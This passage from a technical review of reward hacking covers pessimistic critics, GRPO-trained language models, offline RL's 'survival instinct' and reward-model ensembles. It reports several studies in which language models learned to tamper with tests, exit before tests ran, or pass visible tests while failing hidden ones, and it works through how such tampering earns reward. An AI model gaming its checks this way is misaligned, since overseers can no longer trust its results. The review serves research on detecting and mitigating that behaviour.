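To find out how much the filter contributed, Opryshko and colleagues removed it and froze the reward model after pretraining. The agent then learned from the frozen model's predictions instead of the observed reward. This method matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks, but on Absent Supervisor nine of its ten seeds did worse than the worst Oracle seed.

In one seed on Ant, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its true performance collapsed, a pattern that resembles overestimation. Because this happened in only one seed, the effect on the average was small and not statistically significant.

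The number was inflated because the policy had found movements for which the frozen reward model predicted too much reward. This was an estimation error in the model, which labels for those movements could have corrected. It also caused a reward error shared by TD3's two critics, because both were trained on the model's output as their reward.

### Do better optimisers hack more?

If reward hacking came mainly from inaccurate learning, stronger agents should hack less. Pan and colleagues, whose stalled car at the highway ramp appeared earlier, tested nine faulty rewards in four environments and varied the agents' capability. Five of the rewards led to lower true reward as the agents grew larger:

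| Environment | Learner | Faulty rewards | Lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | PPO | 4 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | PPO | 2 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | IMPALA | 2 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | SAC | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain model size. Other factors also lowered the true return. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the training return about the same but lowered the true return. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true return and then lowered it, even though larger networks had not lowered it.

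A wrong reward can also be harmless when the agent is strong. One Riverraid training reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless and safe at the start of the level. More capable agents are better at raising the training return, but the effect on the true return depends on where the two rewards differ.

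The choice of learning algorithm limits what these results can show about pessimism. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and IMPALA adjust the policy directly and normally use one critic as a baseline, rather than the minimum of several. Only the insulin task used SAC. Current versions of SAC train on the minimum of two critics, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, but *OffCon³* (2021) notes that versions differ and that a later one adopted TD3's pair of Q-functions. The insulin result is evidence about pessimistic critics only if Pan and colleagues used a version that takes this minimum.

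In the insulin task, the training reward measured health risk, and the true reward measured the patient's expected costs. Larger models lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger models' treatment still cost more overall.

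Pan and colleagues always gave the actor and critic networks the same size, so their results don't separate the effect of a better critic from that of a better policy. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, examined 15,247 training episodes from five algorithms, including SAC and Rainbow. In controlled experiments, the frequency of reward hacking depended strongly on how often the agent received the reward and how closely the reward matched the true objective.

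### Hacking without a critic

Many language models now learn by methods that have no critic at all. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The group mean replaces a critic's baseline. The procedure does not predict future reward, bootstrap, or take a maximum over value estimates.

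Suppose a model writes four programs. Three are honest attempts that fail their tests and get 0, and the fourth tampers with the tests and gets 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the tampering program has an advantage of 1.73 and each honest attempt has −0.58. The reward error directly affects the update. Once all four programs tamper with the tests, every advantage is 0, and the reward no longer pushes the model toward or away from tampering.

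Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the gridworlds. Before training, the models did badly on both visible and hidden reward, and the gap between the two appeared only after training. In the boat race, the trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward and near 0 hidden reward, because they had learned the same back-and-forth movement as Rainbow. In the absent-supervisor task, the largest model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden points.

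Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models settled on the hack before they had ever tried the safe policy. Poor exploration probably contributed, but in the boat race a model that tried full laps would find little more reward in them. In their tests without training, a much larger model that completed laps earned 24 visible points, compared with 22 for going back and forth. In the absent-supervisor task, the shortcut earns more whenever the supervisor is away. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the hack there, as one would expect if the reward itself is the main cause.

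One of their other experiments shows that not every failure is reward hacking. In a task about crossing an island, the visible reward was correct, yet the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ended the episode and so avoided the penalty for each further step, which made it better than wandering without finding the goal. A better policy would have earned more reward, but these models failed to find it.

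Coding tasks give similar results. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven of ten models trained with plain GRPO learned to hack. They passed the visible tests on at least 90% of new problems but the full set of tests on less than 2%. Two others collapsed and solved nothing, and the last did not hack but passed the visible tests on only 8% of problems.

Hacking can emerge even when the reward does not value it above a correct solution. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes three GRPO environments where this happened, for coding, medical chat and biographies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used a coding reward that gives a program 3 points if it passes the real tests or if the model's own test function runs without an error, which is the same kind of tie as in the boat race.

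Researchers who want a comparison model that doesn't hack usually repair the reward and keep the algorithm. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) did this with GRPO and a 70-billion-parameter model. Its environment contained 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a program could beat by exiting before they ran. The control models trained on a version without such loopholes. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also trained models with and without loopholes, using RLOO, another method without a critic. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The models with loopholes learned to earn more reward than those without.

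These models hacked their rewards without a critic that could overestimate value, so reward hacking does not require a critic's estimation error. None of the runs used a pessimistic critic, so they don't show whether one would have changed the outcome.

### How long pessimism can delay a hack

Pessimism should have some effect early in training. Before an agent has tried a hack, its critics have no data on it, so their value estimates for it may differ. Taking the minimum of those estimates then makes the hack look less attractive.

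For example, suppose a familiar action is worth 1, and the critics' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.1. The hack is worth 3 under the training reward, but the agent has never tried it, so the critics' independent estimates centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A single critic will rate the hack above the familiar action about 31% of the time. Two critics will both do so only about 10% of the time, so a lucky estimate is less likely to lead a pessimistic agent to try the hack.

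Random exploration will eventually lead to the hack anyway. Suppose that after N tries the estimates centre on 3N/(N + 1), with a standard deviation of 2/√(N + 1). The hack then overtakes the familiar action, on average, after this many tries:

| Rule for ranking actions | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| One critic | 1 |
| Minimum of two critics | 2 |
| Mean minus four standard deviations | 13 |

If random exploration finds the hack once in every thousand steps, even the most cautious rule adopts it after about 13,000 steps. The robots in the experiments trained for 200,000 to a million steps.

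The delay ends because each try adds another accurate record of the wrong reward. The target used by Fujimoto and colleagues takes the minimum of the critics' value estimates but leaves the observed reward unchanged, so with repeated experience the critics' estimates converge on a value that includes the bonus. Xu and Singh (2023) found a corresponding trend in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they altered rewards to favour a policy of their choice, TD3 and a version of double DQN moved closer to that policy as training went on.

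Delaying a hack could still help, because training may end before the agent finds one that takes a long and precise series of actions. But the critics' estimates are just as uncertain for unfamiliar actions that are truly good, so pessimism discourages those too. Pessimism also does little to delay a hack when the ordinary task leads the agent to it, as happened on Reacher.

### The missing comparison

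The direct test would be to train one agent with a single critic and another with several on the same wrong reward, with everything else equal. No clean comparison of this kind has come to light. The nearest is by Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who corrupted the rewards of several algorithms and scored the policies on the original ones. These are the results on HalfCheetah for DDPG, which has one critic, and TD3, which has two:

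| Corruption of the reward | DDPG | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,341 | 9,610 |
| Reversed sign | 7,463 | 7,603 |
| Fixed amount added at random steps | 6,622 | 7,694 |

Reversing the sign of the reward lowered the scores of both DDPG and TD3 by about a fifth. Corrupting the reward at random steps lowered DDPG's score by 29% and TD3's by 20%. One would expect this pattern if TD3's second critic helped against noise but not against systematic error, though the experiment is too indirect to establish that. The corruption affected at most 1% of training steps, and the sign reversals stopped once they reached that limit, so the agents learned mostly from correct rewards. Each score is for the best policy at any point in training, so it doesn't reflect any later decline. TD3 also differs from DDPG in its delayed updates and added noise.

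Other differences between algorithms can matter a great deal. SAC and TD3, which both use two critics, each scored about 3,500 on Hopper with correct rewards. When Xu and colleagues penalised actions close to those of a randomly generated policy, again on at most 1% of steps, SAC's average score fell to 2,220 and TD3's to 159.

A cleaner experiment would change only how TD3 combines its critics. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did this with correct rewards, replacing the minimum with the mean, the maximum or a randomly chosen critic. The minimum gave the highest returns on four robots, including Ant, but the maximum did best on Reacher and Swimmer. Running the same versions on Opryshko and colleagues' altered Ant and Reacher would extend the comparison to wrong rewards. The experiment should record when each version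 first collects the bonus as well as its final true return, because taking the minimum might delay the hack by many thousands of steps and still lead to the same policy.

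## Experiments that train on fixed data with wrong rewards

Unlike an exploring agent, an offline agent can learn how much reward a hack yields only from its dataset, so the dataset's contents limit the damage a wrong reward can do. In some experiments the damage is so small that pessimism seems to correct the reward.

The main evidence comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, in which Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including tuning runs. Most runs used 15 D4RL datasets and 15 from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robotic-arm tasks. They trained agents on each dataset with its true reward and with three wrong ones: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They scored every policy on the true reward.

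The experiments compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic and train a critic to rate the policy as low as the data allow. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. IQL imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. The decision transformer predicts which action a recorded agent would take in a trajectory with a given return, and has no built-in pessimism.

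These are some of ATAC's scores, next to those of plain imitation:

| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay buffer | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, mediocre policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
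| Walker2d, expert policy | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper data from a mediocre policy, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. In the data from a random policy, the robot fell after 22 steps on average. When ATAC trained on that data with the reversed reward, which penalizes every step the robot stays upright, the learned policy still kept the robot upright for 959 of 1,000 steps.

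### The lava and the key

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a five-by-five gridworld, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The true reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other action before reaching the key. The dataset holds 100 copies of an episode that takes the best route to the key and 400 copies of one that runs into lava. Recording stops when the agent hits lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps run out.

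Imitating the most common recorded action led the agent into the lava, for a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration achieved the best possible return, 0.92, when trained with the true reward and with each of the three wrong ones.

The version in this experiment assigns a very low value, V_min, to any action not recorded at that time step. No recorded action follows the lava, so the value there is V_min. Under the reversed reward, going to the key and staying there gives a total reward of −0.92. If V_min is −10, touching the lava gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state worth −10, so that route is worth about −9 and the agent heads for the key. If V_min were only −1, the lava route would be worth about 0 and the agent would take it. The penalty for leaving the data therefore has to outweigh any gain from leaving under the wrong reward.

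### Staying inside the data

Let c(s, a) be 1 for state-action pairs outside the data support and 0 for pairs inside it, and let C(π) be the expected discounted sum of c under policy π. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximise J̃(π) subject to C(π) = 0

even though nobody wrote the constraint into the algorithm. They call this tendency the survival instinct.

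The proof uses the set of rewards that agree with r̃ on the recorded pairs but may be very low elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has low regret under every reward in this set, a property that has been proved for ATAC and PSPI. One of these rewards is r̃ − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ for each step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would have high regret under that reward, so the algorithm cannot have learned such a policy.

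The constraint applies to every future step. Imitation uses only recorded actions, but it can still reach a state where every recording ends, as it does at the lava.

Staying inside the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call a dataset 1/ε-positively biased for a class of rewards if, for every reward in the class, any policy within δ of solving the constrained problem has a true regret of at most ε plus a term proportional to δ. A smaller ε means a stronger bias. Their main theorem bounds the learned policy's true regret by ε plus terms that shrink with more pessimism and more data.

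If the best policy collected all the data, an agent can stay within the data only by following that policy, so it learns the best policy whatever the reward, and ε is 0. Data from a mediocre policy can also be positively biased if failures end episodes early, so that longer episodes are better. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. A wrong reward is also harmless if it ranks the policies that stay within the data in the same order as the true reward.

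"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" describes offline learning as "doubly robust" because it can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. In both cases, the data must cover the best policy. If the reward is wrong and the data are not positively biased, the theorem does not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

To estimate the bias of a real dataset, they train on the three wrong rewards and compute

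estimated bias = J_best / (J_best − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed))

where each J is a true return, and the estimate is infinite if the denominator is zero or negative. Using D4RL scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the mediocre Hopper data and 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah data. For expert Hopper data, where even the worst of the three scores was 110.7, the estimate is infinite. A designer who lacks the true reward can't compute this number, and it reflects only the three rewards that went into it.

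### What the data supplied

A reward of zero everywhere contains no information about hopping, so ATAC must have learned from the states and actions in those datasets and from where their episodes end.

In the theorem about very wide networks, the ensemble's deduction does not depend on the reward labels. The deduction therefore cannot reveal a wrong reward, but it also does not shrink when the reward is useless, so it can still keep the agent within the data. Li and colleagues did not test large ensembles such as SAC-N or MSG, so applying their result to those methods is an inference.

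Some of the missing information came from how the researchers prepared the data, which drew on knowledge of what the designer wants. For Hopper and Walker2d, they removed the transitions in which the robot falls whenever they trained on a wrong reward. An episode's recorded end counts as a state where the agent can remain forever, so a robot could otherwise satisfy the constraint by falling over. Removing those transitions means that falling leads outside the data. For Meta-World, they marked the episode as finished when the arm reached its goal, which makes success a state where the agent can remain. Without that mark, every episode lasts 500 steps, and the data in general have no positive bias.

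Removing the falls from the random-policy Hopper data also raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8. The zero reward scored 22.6, so most of its apparent advantage came from the missing falls. On the mediocre data, ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and the falls removed, still below the 94.0 it scored with the zero reward.

The tuning also used the true reward. For every dataset and every reward, the researchers tried up to four settings of each algorithm's pessimism, kept the one with the best true score, and then evaluated it with new random seeds. A designer with only the wrong reward could not tune this way. The decision transformer needed no such tuning and was mostly insensitive to the reward, but it is not designed to maximise return.

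### Where the effect breaks down

All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. On the mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, they did worse. ATAC scored 41.0 with the reversed reward, about the same as the mediocre policy alone (40.7), whereas imitating the mixture scored 67.9. The data contain both kinds of behaviour, and the reversed reward led the agent to the worse one.

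The replay-buffer datasets for Hopper and Walker2d come from many successive policies, so they contain many ways to survive. On the Hopper version, PSPI kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps with both the true and the reversed reward, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the reversed one. A Hopper that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 1 point per step, which comes to about 31 on D4RL's scale. Apparently, pessimism kept the robot upright and the reversed reward trained it to stay in place.

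Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt when no good reward is available, although it raises the best result achievable with a correct reward.

CQL collapsed on most of the Walker2d data, but the wrong rewards were probably not the main reason:

| Walker2d dataset | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
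| Replay buffer | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mediocre and expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Expert policy | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 |

Once the data contained no falls, CQL failed as badly with the true reward as with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues suspect that its targets become unstable when no episode ends. These runs therefore provide little evidence about how a wrong reward affects CQL, except that the survival instinct was too weak to prevent the failure.

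The Meta-World results were also mixed. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with the reversed reward and 82% with the true reward, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time. On a drawer-opening task, ATAC succeeded 35% of the time with a reward of zero and 72% with the true reward, while imitation succeeded 88% of the time.

The theory also implies that an agent trained only on safe states will stay safe, whatever its reward. The researchers tested this on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark by deleting every transition with a safety cost. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, compared with seven for the best specialised safe-learning algorithm on each task. It exceeded the limit on the others, with costs up to six times the limit in tasks that involve driving in circles.

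### A hack inside the data

The survival instinct does not protect against a hack that the dataset contains in full. Suppose a dataset of the boat race has many episodes, some with proper laps and some with the boat stepping back and forth over one arrow. All episodes last 100 steps, and the data covers both behaviours throughout. If stepping back and forth earned slightly more reward than laps, the agent would learn to step back and forth, and more pessimism would not change its choice. In the theorem, ε would be the full difference between 12.5 laps and none.

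If the dataset contains no trace of the hack, an agent that stays inside the data never performs it. If pieces of the hack appear in different episodes, the agent could still assemble them. The maze experiments with MSG showed that offline learning is good at this kind of assembly, so checking that no single episode contains the hack does not rule it out.

The rewards in these experiments are also unlike most real proxies. The zero reward is a constant. The random labels average 0.5 everywhere, so a critic that smooths over similar transitions also learns something close to a constant, and a constant does no harm if the agent survives either way. The reversed reward is misleading about all behaviour. A typical proxy, such as average velocity in the traffic simulator, agrees with the true reward about most behaviour and is wrong in a few places. Inside the data, it would usually guide the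 agent better than zeros do, but it could also draw the agent towards the recorded episodes where the proxy is wrong. The experiments with these three rewards don't test that risk.

A dataset can also be biased in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning may then go wrong even with the right reward, and that relabelling the data with a different reward won't easily remove social biases from an agent's behaviour.

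### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had noticed the same robustness while looking for datasets on which to test learned rewards. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward. On 12 of 17 D4RL tasks, the performance of advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm whose results they report, fell by less than their threshold of about 20%. On mediocre Hopper data, it scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the average reward.

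They attribute the result to imitation, which is exactly right for this algorithm. It copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, no action turns out better than another, so all the weights are equal and the algorithm becomes plain imitation. The survival instinct also explains how ATAC outscored the policy that collected its data, which imitation can't.

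The results on expert data are weaker evidence than they seem. Shin and colleagues write that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on such data. But on expert HalfCheetah data, the algorithm scored only 468 with the true reward, compared with 4,096 on mediocre data. It had evidently failed to learn from the expert, so a wrong reward could do little to worsen its performance.

The reward mattered most when the recorded behavior had no single goal. In a medium-sized maze, where the recorded agent moved between random destinations, replacing the true reward with a constant lowered the score from 135 to between 30 and 35. In a traffic-merging task with random data, the score was 85 with a constant reward, 160 with the true reward and 117 for acting at random.

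*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced new datasets for studying learned rewards because agents can score well on D4RL even when trained with wrong rewards. Its main Meta-World datasets come from the replay buffers of agents in training. On the task of closing a box, IQL succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward but 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons. On the task of opening a drawer, it succeeded 100% and 98% of the time, respectively. Reward errors can thus greatly reduce offline performance, depending on the task and the data.

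*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets from the same line of work because agents cannot learn their tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mostly avoids D4RL because agents can learn tasks in it from such rewards.

### Corrupting part of the rewards

Other experiments leave most of the rewards intact and corrupt the rest. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered 30% of the transitions in each dataset, changing the states, actions, rewards or next states in separate tests. The critic ensembles EDAC and MSG lost much of their performance, especially when the states or next states were wrong. IQL held up better against corrupted rewards, and further tests suggested that this was mainly because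 it imitates recorded actions. Staying close to the data again protected the agent better than relying on disagreement among critics.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the loss from corruption in IQL is at most proportional to √(ζ/N), where N is the number of transitions and ζ measures the total corruption. This term goes to zero as the dataset grows if the number of faulty labels stays fixed, but it never shrinks if every label has the same systematic error, because ζ then grows as fast as N.

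Small random changes to the rewards often make little difference, so *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) replaces a share of the rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, multiplied by a chosen corruption scale. It notes that offline algorithms fail under corruption of this size. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) uses a harsher setting for the same reason. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the large random corruption to both the dataset and the online training that follows.

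This kind of corruption adds much noise but barely misspecifies the reward. If 30% of the labels, chosen at random, are replaced with random numbers that average zero, the average label for an action falls from r to 0.7r. Every policy's expected return shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies does not change. *Tackling Data Corruption* also tests a harsher, adversarial version that replaces a reward r with −εr. With ε = 1 and 30% of the labels corrupted, the average is 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, which still preserves the ranking. With this ε, the ranking would reverse only if the attack changed more than half of the labels. An algorithm that does well on these tests can handle noisy labels, but it may still fail when a proxy reward ranks policies wrongly.

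### Conservative training before online learning

Staying inside the data protects an agent only until it starts to collect its own. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that cautious training leads to more reward hacking afterwards.

The experiment used three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, each trained with direct preference optimisation. This method raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The versions differed in β (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), a setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Each version was then trained online on school mathematics problems. The training reward was the mean score of three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

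The researchers define the Goodhart gap as the training reward minus the true reward, after dividing each by its own starting value. They measure damage as the area under the gap wherever it is positive. This area rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then to 145.8 as β increased.

"Conservative" here means staying close to a reference model. The method uses no critics, and the online phase maximises the mean of the reward models' outputs with no penalty for their disagreement. The experiment therefore concerns a different kind of caution from taking the minimum of several critics.

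The evidence for the paper's own claim is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three values of β and gave no error bars. They reported the perfect ordering as significant at the 5% level, but three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six.

The measure of damage is also fragile. The gap was negative for most of the training, meaning that the training reward had risen less than accuracy relative to their starting values, but the area ignores negative gaps. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.00000012, turning a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million. If that is what happened, the extreme value reflects an improvement in accuracy. The paper does not report the accuracy figures needed to tell whether any of the three models got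 worse at mathematics.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β narrows the range of the model's answers, which pushes them away from the reward models' training data, where the reward models are unreliable. But the three models' answers were almost equally varied before online training, and the most conservative model's answers were closest to the reward models' data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. However, the proof in the appendix shows that variety increases with β, while the proposition it is meant to support says the opposite.

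In the online phase, β also set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the offline model. The three runs therefore differed in both offline and online training, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

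## Experiments with ensembles of learned reward models

In most of the experiments so far, an agent's critics all learned from one reward. When the reward is learned, researchers can train several reward models and then train the policy on their combined scores, so that pessimism applies to the reward itself.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data usually consist of comparisons. Each record contains a prompt x, two answers, and a label for the answer that a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the answers' rewards into a probability:

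P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73% probability, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% probability. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. This raises the reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

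The formula uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the labels equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this constant makes an ensemble's minimum meaningless. Suppose one model scores two answers 9 and 8, and another scores them 1 and 2. The minimum is 1 for the first answer and 2 for the second, so the second model alone determines the ranking. They add a small training penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls every model's scores towards the same zero point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses several models trained by direct preference optimisation, and subtracts each model's average score on held-out answers to the prompt before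 taking the minimum.

The data can also leave the size of a reward difference poorly determined. If the labels always favour one answer over another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so the data place no upper limit on that gap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the reward error can be arbitrarily large even for a model that minimises the loss perfectly.

### Which errors depend on the random seed

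Some of a reward model's error is statistical, because the number of comparisons is limited and chance events in training determine how the model scores responses the comparisons don't cover. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of the same size to judge summaries, and the models agreed with held-out labels 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. The labels did not determine those choices, and an ensemble can help with them because its members disagree.

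Other errors don't depend on the random seed. If labellers favour confident wording, every model trained on their labels will tend to favour it too. If labellers are told to judge summaries only on whether they are factual, but the designer also wants them to be informative, the labels leave out part of the goal. Networks with similar pretraining may also share errors that don't come from the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, distinguishes between estimating a reward from noisy comparisons and what it calls "decision-making under model misspecification".

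### A simulated true reward

An early and optimistic result comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. The literature calls such a stand-in a gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which answer got the label "better".
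2. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers.
3. They trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. All five had the same pretraining and the same data, and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.
4. They optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against the five models' combined score, and measured the result with the gold model.

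They compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R₅:

| Combined score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | mean(R) |
| Worst case | min(R) |
| Variance-penalised | mean(R) − λ · var(R) |

They also optimised with both best-of-n selection and PPO. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, here with n up to 12,500. PPO changes the language model itself, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

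In best-of-n selection with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score did not fall as n increased when the ensemble used the worst-case or variance-penalised score, but it eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean and the labels were noisy.

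Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic scores reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The pessimistic scores still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy.

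With noisy labels, penalising the ensemble's spread helped more than the theorem about very wide networks would suggest, since noise in shared labels doesn't affect the spread of such networks. The five real networks therefore probably fitted the flipped labels in somewhat different ways.

### What the combined scores assume

Coste and colleagues justify the worst-case score by arguing that it prevents reward hacking as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. That member can differ from answer to answer, but there must be one for every answer the policy finds.

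Even then, the true reward can fall. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 10 and a lowest score of 2, and answer B has a true reward of 5 and a lowest score of 4. The minimum overestimates neither answer, but optimising it moves the policy from A to B and halves the true reward. The premise guarantees only that the true reward is at least as high as the minimum. If all the members overestimate an answer, the minimum does too, and the scores alone can't reveal the problem, as Afrin and Shihab's identification proof showed.

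Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three scores are versions of one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−R/β)]

Here r̃ is the score the policy trains on, and the expectation is an average over the ensemble members. The formula approaches the mean score as β becomes very large and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance-penalised score.

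Suppose eight of ten members score an answer 2 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64. With β = 1, the formula gives 1.18 and the normal approximation gives 1.28. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.16, but the approximation gives −1.6, which is lower than any member's score, so a strong variance penalty can be more pessimistic than taking the minimum. If all ten members score the answer 2, every version gives 2 for any β.

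The variance is also hard to estimate from a few ensemble members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members and normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate is about 71%.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on real preference data and varied how much their members had in common. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

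They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all come from the same pretrained model, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, while each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different one.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without factual errors. The reward models for the first two learned from human preferences, and those for the third learned from a dataset for judging whether one text follows from another.

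For Reddit summaries and the largest reward models, best-of-n selection gave these win rates, with the mean as the combined score:

| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90% |

The win rate is the share of prompts for which a still larger reward model scored the selected summary above a summary from the language model before optimisation. The pretraining ensemble raised the win rate from 85.3% to 90%, which cut the share of prompts without a win by about a third. A fine-tuning ensemble achieved less than half of that gain. The method of combining scores mattered little by comparison. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, although cautious scores had a slight advantage for summaries with the smaller reward models.

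Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n selection did. Some policies hacked the reward, and their scores from the larger reward model fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tuning ensembles, and least with pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size.

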